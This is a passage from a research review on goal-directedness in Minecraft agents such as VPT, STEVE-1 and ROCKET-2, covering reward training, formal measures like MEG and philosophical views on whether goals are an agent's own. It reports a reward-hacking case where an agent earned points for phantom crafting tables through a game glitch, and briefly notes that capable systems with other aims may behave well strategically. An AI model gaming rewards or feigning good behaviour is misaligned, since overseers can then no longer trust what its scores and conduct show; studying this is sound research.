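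A better test would use a case where imitating people and pursuing reward lead to different actions. A person who has just made a diamond pickaxe has little use for a second and usually goes on to something else, but the reward is uncapped and gives 8 points for every further pickaxe. An experimenter could start the agent deep underground with a diamond pickaxe, sticks and a crafting table, and watch for ten minutes. If the agent kept mining diamonds and turned them into more pickaxes, a tendency towards the rewarded outcome would explain its play better than imitation does. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because only 2.5% of episodes contained even one diamond pickaxe, which gave the agent few chances in training to get points for a second.

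### Crafting tables that don't exist

*AI Finds A Way* describes a stranger effect of the same reward, in which an agent learned to collect the points for a crafting table without making one. Minecraft's recipe book lets a player click on an item to lay out its ingredients. If the player closes the inventory before the ingredients appear, the item can show up in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The game doesn't record it as crafted and the player can't use it, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to do this when reward training started directly from the VPT model trained on web video, and without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe. Agents that had first been trained to imitate early-game videos didn't do this.

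The story is plausible, since the reward was given for obtaining items rather than for crafting them, and Jeff Clune is an author of both papers. But Baker and colleagues don't mention the glitch in their account of the reward training, and the two descriptions conflict. In *AI Finds A Way*, the run failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. In the VPT paper, the run that started from the model trained on web video got as far as mining iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and therefore the ability to use a crafting table. The glitch may have dominated an earlier run, or only some episodes.

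The exploit is a poor way to earn points. A phantom table earns one point but forfeits the 20 points, out of 24 before diamonds, that depend on a real one. An agent that tended towards the highest total would make the real table. The exploit fits an agent that learns mostly from immediate rewards, since the point arrives at once and the agent reached the later items too rarely for their rewards to compete. According to *AI Finds A Way*, an agent that reaches the later items often enough learns to treat the shortcut as a dead end. In this case, reward training produced a behaviour that imitation was unlikely to produce, but it was closer to a bad habit than to a plan.

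### What STEVE-1 inherits

Experiments with STEVE-1 can show whether the effects of reward training last when a policy later learns to follow instructions. Lifshitz and colleagues trained it for 100 million frames from each of four sets of starting weights: random weights, VPT after web video, VPT after early-game cloning, and VPT after reward training. They compared the four resulting agents on collecting items and travelling, with goals given as video.

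The version that started from random weights dug dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees. The reward-trained version generally did best and was noticeably better at crafting and chopping trees, which Lifshitz and colleagues attribute to the enormous amount of computing used in its reward training. Judging by their label, its weights came from reward training that started directly from the web-video model, as in the run that stopped at furnaces, and not from the run that made diamond pickaxes.

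This comparison shows that skill survives instruction training, but not whether a trained-in goal does, because the researchers only measured tasks they had asked the agent to do. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a goal survives, and there are arguments on both sides.

Imitating millions of frames of contractors' play should weaken a tendency that the contractors don't share. STEVE-1's reduced wood-gathering under unrelated instructions also suggests this, since logs are the first item in the reward. But nothing in the training specifically removes old tendencies, and Lifshitz and colleagues warn that biases from pretraining may remain after instruction training. Classifier-free guidance wouldn't remove them either, since it amplifies only the difference that the instruction makes and doesn't reduce an old tendency.

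The comparison is blurred further because every version of STEVE-1 imitated reward-trained agents to some extent, since they generated some of the 15 million frames of machine play. When Lifshitz and colleagues switched between two agents within an episode, they avoided pairing two reward-trained ones because these "all act quite similarly". One of those agents had started from the web-video model and the other from a model cloned on house-building, so the reward seems to have made them behave similarly despite their different starting points.

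A simple, direct test would be to put the materials for a wooden pickaxe in the agent's inventory, tell it to look at the sky, and count how often each of the four versions makes the pickaxe anyway. If the reward-trained version did so much more often than the others, the tendency would have persisted through the instruction training.

### Rewarding whichever goal was given

VPT's reward favours the same items in every episode. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded an agent for reaching whichever goal it was given (*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*). They started from ROCKET-2, an agent whose user shows it the target by outlining it on a picture taken from another viewpoint.

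The training software generated about 100,000 tasks. For each one, it chose a random place in a random world, added blocks or animals, took a picture from some angle and outlined one visible object. It then placed the agent some distance away with the equipment it needed, such as a bow and 64 arrows for archery. The agent received a reward only if it carried out the requested interaction with the outlined object.

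Average success rose from 7% to 28%, and success at archery from under 1% to 28%. In a separate test, the agent had about 30 seconds to reach a target it couldn't see from its starting point. It succeeded 48% of the time, while most earlier agents almost always failed. The agent learned more quickly to reach distant targets when it trained on a mixture of near and distant ones than when it trained on distant ones alone, presumably because the easy tasks gave it successes to learn from.

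The KL penalty again proved necessary. Cai and colleagues used the same initial strength and decay as VPT, and performance collapsed late in training without it. They put the two policies in the other order, however, and that version has a simple solution. For a single decision, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(a | o, g) ∝ π_ref(a | o, g) · exp(A(a) / β),

where π_ref is the policy before reward training, A(a) is how much the action raises the expected reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the cloned policy draws its bow with probability 1%, and drawing it raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. With β = 0.2, the second factor is e^2.5, about 12, and the probability rises to 11%. With β = 0.027, the factor is about a hundred million and the agent is practically certain to draw. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how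 the falling penalty shifts control from habit to results.

The formula has the same form as the one for a perfect imitator, except that it uses a measure of how much the action helps instead of how often the goal followed the action in the recordings. The rise in archery suggests that these two quantities can differ widely.

#### Why this need not add a fixed goal

If a world has one sheep and one chest, and the marked target is the sheep in half of the tasks and the chest in the other half, an agent that always hunts the sheep succeeds at most half the time. Only an agent that uses the mark can succeed every time. Training on many such tasks therefore rewards the agent for bringing about whichever outcome is marked. Cloning trains the policy less strongly to use the goal, whereas in reward training an agent that reaches the wrong target gets no reward. Reward training supplies the measure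 of progress that Colas and colleagues' definition of a goal requires, but that measure is in the training software, and the network need not contain a copy.

The best evidence that reward training improved pursuit of the goal, and not just aim or movement, comes from a small wheeled robot that Cai and colleagues controlled with the same policies, without further training. The robot had to reach a yellow ball hidden behind a cardboard box. ROCKET-2 often turned on the spot and succeeded in 3 of 12 attempts, while the reward-trained policy succeeded in 8 of 12. The reward-trained policy went round the box on either side, and in three attempts it recovered from a badly wrong start. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in 20, so the success counts are only suggestive. The recoveries are perhaps stronger evidence,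 since the robot corrected its own course towards the target.

Reward training doesn't work equally well for every kind of goal or model. When Cai and colleagues gave STEVE-1 the same reward training with text goals, its success stayed near zero. They attribute this to language giving an agent little help in finding a target it can't see. But STEVE-1 differed from ROCKET-2 in its network and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal's form. *World2Minecraft* (2026) compared reward training with supervised training on examples for language models that follow navigation instructions in Minecraft. On its harder task, which uses several images, supervised training worked better for a model with three billion parameters, but the difference was much smaller for one with seven billion.

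A policy trained on varied goals may still acquire fixed tendencies. Moving quickly, looking around and staying alive help with nearly every target, so training may strengthen them whatever the instruction. Skills that the reward didn't encourage, such as climbing on a pillar of blocks or using a shield, stayed rare even when they would have helped. Every task ended with the agent going to an object or an animal and, usually, doing something to it. The policy might do the same when nobody has marked anything, and running it with a blank goal picture would show whether it does.

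## Formal measures of goal-directedness applied to these policies

An agent that goes to whichever target a user marks clearly depends on the mark, but its success rate doesn't measure how well a goal explains its behaviour. Several formal definitions of goal-directedness try to measure this. Most develop the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. Researchers have tried the definitions on small grid worlds, causal diagrams and language models, so applying them to VPT or STEVE-1 means extrapolating from the published work.

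### Predicting a policy from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a candidate *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome, and calculate how well it predicts the policy's actions. The prediction can't simply be that the policy always takes the best action, because a clumsy agent can have a goal too. So for every average utility that some policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, compared with a uniform guess:

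MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_t ( log π′(a_t | o_t) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the policy under study, the maximum runs over the most random policies π′, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over play generated by π. For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π′(a | o) ∝ exp(β · E[U | a, o]),

where β measures how consistently the policy picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses uniformly, and as β grows it almost always picks the best one.

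In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Its MEG with respect to getting cheese is 0.19 *nats* (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2, about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

A similar example works for an instruction-conditioned policy. Suppose a user asks for wood or dirt with equal chance, the agent gets one or the other, and it obeys 90% of the time. Take "do what was asked" as the utility function, with a value of 1 if the material matches the instruction and 0 if not. The candidate predictions are policies that obey with some fixed probability, and the best of them obeys 90% of the time. The score is

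0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

If the utility function is "get wood" instead, the instruction doesn't affect the value of wood, so each candidate prediction gives a fixed probability of getting wood whatever the user asks for. The obedient agent gets wood half the time overall, so the best prediction is 50% and the score is 0. A policy that gets wood 90% of the time whatever the instruction scores the reverse, 0.37 against "get wood" and 0 against "do what was asked".

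An observer often doesn't know which utility function to try. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves, such as the functions of certain *target variables*. They note that this fully measures the goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions only if the instruction is a target variable. If the material is the only target variable in the example, a utility function can favour wood, favour dirt or be indifferent, and the obedient policy scores 0 on all three. If the instruction is a target variable too, the policy scores 0.37.

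The next table adds a policy with a habit that the instruction only partly overrides. The policy gets wood 90% of the time when asked for wood, but dirt only 60% of the time when asked for dirt.

| Policy | "Do what was asked" | "Get wood" | Best function of instruction and material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Gets wood 90% of the time regardless | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
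| Wood habit, partly overridden | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in the right-hand column don't distinguish obedience from a fixed preference, because "get wood" is also a function of both variables. Subtracting the best score for the material alone separates them, leaving 0.37 for the obedient policy, 0 for the one that always prefers wood and 0.15 for the one with the habit. In this example, the remainder equals the mutual information between instruction and action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

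A policy can therefore be directed at doing what was asked without being directed at any fixed outcome. The score for "do what was asked" measures how strongly given goals influence the policy, and the score for "get wood" measures the influence of a trained-in goal. STEVE-1 seems to fall between the first and third rows of the table. It collected less wood than uninstructed VPT when the instruction was unrelated to wood, which suggests obedience, but it also opened its inventory in every run where the goal clip showed the sky.

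MEG does not depend on the sign of the utility function, so an agent that always does the opposite of what the user asks gets the full 0.69 for "do what was asked", the same as a perfectly obedient one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that multiplying by the sign of the agent's advantage over random play would make the contrary agent's score negative. The unsigned version makes some sense for instruction-following, since the contrary agent uses the instruction as fully as the obedient one does.

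### Separating the instruction from the skill

In real Minecraft, most of an agent's MEG would come from basic skill. Even if the only choice at each step were whether to press or release the attack button, an agent that reliably held it for the 60 steps a log takes would score 60 × ln 2, or about 42 nats, for the goal "get a log". Uninstructed VPT, which chops trees by default, would also get much of this score. The 0.37 nats that come from obeying an instruction would be small by comparison.

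One remedy is to score only coarse choices, such as which of two objects the agent goes to first. Another is to replace the uniform guess with the policy's default behaviour, so that the score measures only what the instruction adds. STEVE-1's classifier-free guidance suits this second option. Its formula for the guided policy matches the one for the most random policies, with the default behaviour in place of uniform choice. The utility is the log-probability that the goal clip follows the action, and β is 1 + λ, so a user who raises λ also raises β.

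In the earlier example of an agent told to get dirt, the default probability of digging was 12%, and guidance raised it as shown below. The third column gives the ordinary MEG for "dig", and the fourth gives MEG with the default behaviour as the baseline.

| λ | Probability of digging | Compared with a uniform guess | Compared with default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.43 |
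| 2 | 73% | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.60 | 2.00 |

Measured against a uniform guess, the policy scores the same at λ = 0 as at λ = 2, although at λ = 0 it mostly keeps walking. Measured against default behaviour, the score rises steadily as the instruction gains influence. However, this second measure gives no credit for digging that the agent would have done anyway, so it can't detect a trained-in goal. The two baselines measure different things, and a full description of STEVE-1 would need both.

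The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal without the wind pushing it off a cliff. For optimal agents, MEG with respect to the reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because doing well on an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When they allowed any utility function over the squares, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted its path better than the reward did. By the same reasoning, STEVE-1's success at exploring is weaker evidence that it is pursuing the instructed goal than its success at getting dirt, because VPT already explores without instructions.

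MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about long tasks. Suppose the agent's choices in the first minute affect a later outcome only through the complete situation at the end of that minute, including the agent's memory. Those choices must then score at least as high for goal-directedness toward that situation as toward the later outcome. An agent aiming for a diamond pickaxe must therefore already score as goal-directed after a minute. The converse doesn't hold, so a high score after a minute wouldn't show that the reward-trained VPT agent was aiming for diamonds, since the reward mostly strengthened its pursuit of the next item.

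### Adapting when actions have different effects

A policy can score highly on MEG because its habits happen to suit the test worlds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition meant to exclude such cases, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe may be the right shape to reduce the flow of water, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

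Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, the ice sends it the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 90%. An experimenter can change either probability, give the mouse enough trials to learn of the change, and see whether its choices change. If they do, the experimenter can then break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a causal model as a decision, a goal or neither.

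Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent separates a trained network from the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

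By this test, STEVE-1 in use would not be an agent. If a game update made dirt vanish when hit, it would presumably go on digging when told to get dirt. A new instruction does change its behaviour, but the network observes an instruction just as it observes a frame, and its rule for turning observations into actions stays the same. Policies with memory may be an exception. A policy trained with rewards in many worlds with different controls could learn to try each control, remember what happened and use the one that worked. It would then adapt even with frozen weights.

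The definition also distinguishes the training methods in earlier sections. Suppose button A leads to a clip of dirt 80% of the time and button B 20% of the time, and each is pressed equally often in the recorded play. The researchers then swap the buttons' effects, replay the same presses in the changed game, and train the policy again. Ideal training would give the following results.

| Training | Presses A for "dirt" before the swap | After the swap |
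|---|---|---|
| Cloning without goals | 50% | 50% |
| Cloning with hindsight-relabelled goals | 80% | 20% |
| Reward for reaching the goal | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

Plain cloning copies the presses regardless of their results. A policy cloned from play recorded after the swap would have been different, but only because the players had adapted. Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them, and for VPT that process includes the contractors and video makers.

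STEVE-1 is trained with hindsight relabelling, which labels frames with what came later. This method adapts to the swap even if no player notices it, because the labels come from what happened, so the link between "dirt" and the buttons reverses. But the policy only matches how often each button led to dirt, whereas reward training moves all the way to the better button. By this definition, STEVE-1's training has some agency, unlike VPT's pretraining, but less than ROCKET-2's reward training.

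The result depends on which variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. VPT's reward, for example, gives points for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In a model that includes crafting tables but not points, the table counts as a goal in itself, because a retrained agent would still make tables even if they stopped being useful for making tools. Adding the points to the model makes them the goal and the table a means of earning them. This second model better fits the account of an agent that collected points for unusable crafting tables.

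MacDermott and colleagues point out further problems with Kenton and colleagues' algorithm. Someone has to specify which variables are *mechanisms*, meaning the rules by which one thing affects another, and the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on that choice. The algorithm also gives a yes-or-no answer where a matter of degree seems more natural, and it is hard to run on real systems. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their own measure, MEG, has a weakness too, because it is calculated on the situations the agent normally meets. They suggest calculating it after deliberate changes to the environment. The untried test with a chest full of dirt would involve such a change.

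### Agent or device

MEG and the adaptation test both examine a candidate goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the goal with a rival explanation that has no goal in it. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a system that approximately optimises some utility function. Given the inputs x and the actions y, they use Bayes' rule with equal starting odds:

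P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

M_g is the probability of the actions averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is the probability averaged over many possible rules.

The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible rules set the next move based on the last move and whatever was directly ahead.

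| Path | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent, if the model allows changes of goal |
| Random moves | Device, with 92% probability |

The policy that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, because a simple reaction rule could hardly have produced its route. The rule "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts the wall-follower's behavior better than a desire to avoid walls does, even though the wall-follower looks as though it has that desire.

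Instructable policies often change goals, and Orseau and colleagues' model of a changing goal could describe them. Each change lowers the log-likelihood of the agent explanation by roughly ln(t + 1) + ln N nats, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of possible goals. For a policy with 11 goals that switches at step 3,000, this is about 10 nats, which is small compared with the evidence that thousands of purposeful actions can supply. An observer who can't see the instructions would take STEVE-1 for an agent that keeps changing goals, though the instructions would make most of the changes predictable.

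Orseau and colleagues' definition of an agent doesn't require planning. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which picks a move in Go without searching ahead. A full description of the network would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its play well. By the same argument, the reward-trained VPT would be an agent that wants a diamond pickaxe, even though it may be driven only by a few seconds of memory and a chain of habits.

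For cloned policies, the argument leaves out the most serious rival explanation, which is imitation. "It does what players did shortly before a scene like this" is about as short as "it wants dirt" if the observer has a good model of typical players. Orseau and colleagues' comparison gives the agent explanation a model of the world and a way of finding the best actions without penalty, so a fair comparison would give the imitation explanation a model of players on similar terms. Imitation may then be the better explanation, since STEVE-1 dug in every run where the clip showed someone collecting seeds. Players who dig may also collect seeds, but an agent that wanted only seeds would have little reason to dig.

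Kenton and colleagues object that the Bayesian comparison works poorly when there are few possible behaviours. A single choice between wood and dirt already has a very short description, so attributing a goal can't shorten it. They also object that the comparison uses only what the system did, and might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Longer and more varied runs would address the first objection, but only an experiment that changes the situation can address the second.

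### Sampling policies with and without goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of how a policy could have arisen. One way to generate policies is to choose an action at random for every state. Another is to draw a random reward function and take a policy that does nearly the best possible under it. A third does the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places and so should favour policies that look far ahead. Their measure is the ratio of a policy's probability under the more goal-directed method to its probability under the less goal-directed one, for instance

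G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

Nobody could calculate these probabilities for a large network, so Xu and Rivera generate policies by both methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives probability c to the more goal-directed method, G is c/(1 − c).

In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, policies that never stay in the same state and that keep more next states within reach were more likely to have come from a reward function. But the classifiers did badly at distinguishing policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary random rewards.

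In the wood-and-dirt example, an agent that always does one thing for each instruction has four possible policies: obey, do the opposite, always get wood, or always get dirt. Random choice produces each with probability 1/4. If the reward depends only on the material, the best policy is "always wood" half the time and "always dirt" half the time, so the measure gives each of these a score of 2 and the obedient policy a score of 0. If each combination of instruction and material has its own random reward, all four policies score 1. Obedience doesn't score higher than a fixed preference in either case, because random reward functions don't favor matching the instruction. MEG can single out obedience only because someone supplies "do what was asked" as a candidate goal or compares scores with and without the instruction.

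Xu and Rivera also tested a version of the idea on the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They trained some copies on maths problems with a correction at every token (a word or part of a word) and others with a correction at a single random token, as a stand-in for sparse reward. A classifier trained on the networks' activations learned to tell the two groups apart. On copies trained with a different set of maths problems, it scored the models corrected at one token highest, those corrected at ten tokens in between, and those corrected at every token lowest.

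Xu and Rivera speculate that ordinary pretraining of a language model acts like a very dense reward signal, and that it might produce capable systems that aren't goal-directed. Behavioural cloning is dense in the same sense, since it corrects the policy on every one of its 20 actions a second. During its reward training, ROCKET-2 received a reward only for completing the requested interaction, which is sparse, but a KL penalty also applied at every action. By this reasoning, the training became sparser in effect as the penalty shrank. This is only suggestive, because a classifier that detects sparse training identifies how a network was trained, and nobody has shown that the features it uses are related to pursuing a goal.

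### Objections and replies

Simple devices score well. A thermostat that always makes the right choice, in a room that is too cold half the time, earns the full 0.69 nats per decision, compared with the obedient agent's 0.37. A two-line script that fetches whatever the user names earns the same score as the thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues accept that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and larger problems with more decisions allow higher scores. For Orseau and colleagues, the thermostat is a borderline case because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state. Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat, but their criterion also excludes every frozen policy that can't adapt.

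It seems better to accept the low bar for goal-directedness, which a thermostat meets because its behaviour depends on the temperature it keeps. The interesting difference between a thermostat and GROOT-2 is the variety of situations in which one goal predicts the behaviour. A test with many starting positions, obstacles and routes can reveal that difference, while a test with a single decision can't.

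The result depends on the chosen goals and tests. In the wood-and-dirt example, suppose the user asks for wood 90% of the time instead of half. The obedient policy then scores 0.22 against "get wood", although it has no preference for wood. The policy with the fixed preference scores 0.22 against "do what was asked", because it usually matches the instruction by chance. Balanced instructions avoid this error, but no test covers every situation. The result depends just as much on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally directed at its own actions, given a flexible enough set of utility functions, so any such agent can look purposeful if its actions count as the outcome. They interpret MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer left out the right variable.

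Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other policy. MEG gives every policy 0 there, and they take this to mean that all policies are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. It seems more natural to read the 0 as no evidence either way.

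How finely to describe a goal is a harder question. A mouse that goes for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and defining every such alternative precisely is impractical outside toy examples. The same goes for STEVE-1, which might be after dirt, digging, or a view that resembles the clip. An experimenter can separate any two of these by finding a situation where they call for different actions, but the experiment will always leave finer alternatives open.

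They also distinguish wanting a goal from being able to reach it, and discuss a method by Everitt and colleagues for separating the two. The method first measures what an agent can do in controlled tests, then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. STEVE-1 could build a tower when a person prompted each step, but almost never from the tower clip alone. By this method it would count as making poor use of its abilities, unless putting steps in order is an ability it lacks.

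*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further than Rajcic and Søgaard by holding that a system can generally be read as an agent in many different ways, and by questioning whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about interpretation by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because the score is always relative to candidate objectives. This reply is largely sufficient for instructable policies. A user wants to know whether "what I asked for" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "what it always does", and anyone can write down and test both candidates. The reply doesn't help with whether a policy really has a goal, apart from any candidate.

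Behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Two networks can act identically in every test even if one compares the scene with a goal and the other continues familiar sequences. MEG would give them the same score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that success becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to behave well. Its title indicates that it tests both behaviour and internal representations.

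MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend MEG to utility functions defined on a network's hidden states. For STEVE-1, a researcher could look for an internal quantity that rises as the scene comes to match the goal embedding, then calculate how well the goal of raising it predicts the agent's next action. A high score would suggest that the network contains a measure of its own progress, particularly if artificially raising the quantity made the agent stop early. If no such quantity existed, STEVE-1 could still score highly for following instructions, but its success would come from associations between clips and key presses.

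## Whether a goal must be self-chosen to be one's own

Under the formal measures, STEVE-1 can count as having the goal of getting dirt when a user has asked for dirt, because the measures ignore where a goal came from. Many people would say the goal is the user's and STEVE-1 only serves it. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would make the goal STEVE-1's own. Some think the system has to choose the goal, some think the goal only has to explain what the system does, and others think the system must have learned from the consequences of its actions.

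### Agents that set their own goals

In the methods that Colas and colleagues survey, an autotelic agent (one that selects its own goals) starts with an empty memory and repeats a loop.

1. Observe the starting situation.
2. Draw a goal embedding from a *goal sampler*, a rule or network that picks among possible goals.
3. Play for a while with an instruction-conditioned policy that takes this embedding as its goal, and store the play in memory.
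4. Take some of the stored play, relabel it in hindsight, and score it with the agent's own reward function.
5. Train the policy on these scores by reinforcement learning, then update the goal representations, the reward function and the sampler.

STEVE-1 has only part of this machinery. Its policy could carry out the third step, and hindsight relabelling produced its training data. But it has no sampler and no reward function, and its weights don't change during play.

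Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, call agents that follow written instructions "not truly autotelic in the sense that they do not set their own goals". They note that the Greek roots of "autonomous" mean deciding one's own rules. An agent that decided everything without regard to people's needs would be autonomous in a radical sense, but they think it would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They settle on a weaker notion of autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals and to learn to achieve them from one's own signals.

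This weaker notion allows for outside influence. A teacher can affect how an agent represents goals or which ones it samples. According to Sigaud and colleagues, children take ownership of the goals they discover in free play, and a tutor then has to draw them away from their existing goals towards the set task.

In this literature, the case for self-chosen goals is mostly about learning. An agent with a fixed set of tasks eventually masters them and stops changing, while one that sets its own goals can keep finding new things to practise. That is a good reason to build such agents, but it doesn't show that a goal given from outside isn't a goal, and Colas and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their terms, STEVE-1 represents goals but doesn't choose them.

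Some theorists who model agency on living organisms require more than choice. They hold that the standards by which an action succeeds or fails have to arise from the system itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this condition because it dies without food, so failure is bad for it whatever anyone thinks. STEVE-1 doesn't meet it, because its weights are the same whether it digs or stands still, and only the user's purposes make standing still a failure. An autotelic agent whose programmers wrote its reward function doesn't meet it either.

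This view looks too narrow, since people have goals that don't help them stay alive, such as finishing a crossword, and some that put their lives at risk. Its defenders can reply that such goals grow out of habits and ways of life that people themselves sustain. They can add that without such an origin, nothing distinguishes a system's own goal from one that an observer reads into it.

### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

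*Interpretationists* deny that a goal needs any particular origin. They hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). On this view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*).

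Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, trace the view to Donald Davidson and to Dennett, who holds that a system this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". They also describe a related view that defines a desire by what the system is disposed to do. On Robert Stalnaker's version, a system desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. By this definition, the VPT agent that punches a villager under oak leaves could want wood and be wrong about where the wood is.

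Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a character in Smallville, a simulated town whose residents use a language model to decide what to do. The designers gave this character a description that included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The character then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the goal of holding a party ties these conversations together and that little else would. They count it as a desire even though the designers wrote it.

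One objection is that this makes desires too easy to attribute, since one could say that a thermometer wants to show the right temperature. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, interpretationists such as Dennett reply that the attribution counts only if it explains the thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The online essay *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* gives the example of a hammer, which people understand perfectly well from what it is designed to do. The same is true of most computer programs.

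Imitation explains STEVE-1's failures with towers and seeds more easily than a goal does. An interpretationist should therefore say that STEVE-1 wants what the user asks for only loosely, and mainly in activities that last a few seconds. The case for attributing a goal to ROCKET-2 is stronger, because "it is trying to reach that hay bale" accounts for its routes round either side of the house.

Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between basic and derivative meaning helps to state the suspicion that STEVE-1's goals really belong to the user. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and its meaning is basic. A photocopy of the page also refers to him, even if someone made it by accident, but only because the biographer did, so its meaning is derivative. Similarly, one might say that STEVE-1 pursues dirt only in a derivative sense, because a user wanted dirt and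 recorded players dug for it.

The comparison can't settle the question, though, because Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only things with beliefs, desires and intentions produce basic meaning. To apply it, one would already need to know whether STEVE-1 has desires. Something can also come from another person and still become one's own. For example, a reader who learns Shakespeare's year of birth from the biography believes it herself.

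Better evidence would be something the source didn't supply. Lederman and Mahowald argue that when language models use newly invented names for newly invented things, copying becomes a strained explanation. For a Minecraft agent, the equivalent would be reaching the outcome in a way that neither the instruction nor the recorded play contained. Lifshitz and colleagues report no such case for STEVE-1.

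A disposition may not be enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. In one case they cite, a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't care about hearing anything. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to something only when the disposition comes from reasoning towards the agent's basic goals, which would exclude compulsions and rote habits.

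Their concern is whether satisfying a desire makes a life go better, but the distinction also explains why one might hesitate to call STEVE-1's goal its own, even if it doesn't matter who set the goal. When STEVE-1 digs on request, it has a lot in common with the man and the radios. The Smallville character also received its goal from someone else, but it is less like him because its invitations follow from a plan for the party.

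### Learning from the consequences of action

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not. Supervised learning, which includes behavioural cloning, trains a network to reproduce the right output for each example.

Supervised and reinforcement learning systems both meet a criterion for agency that Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, since both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to an output's *instrumental value*, its usefulness for what comes later. Butlin says the resulting systems exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode, while supervised systems merely learn to produce better outputs for individual inputs.

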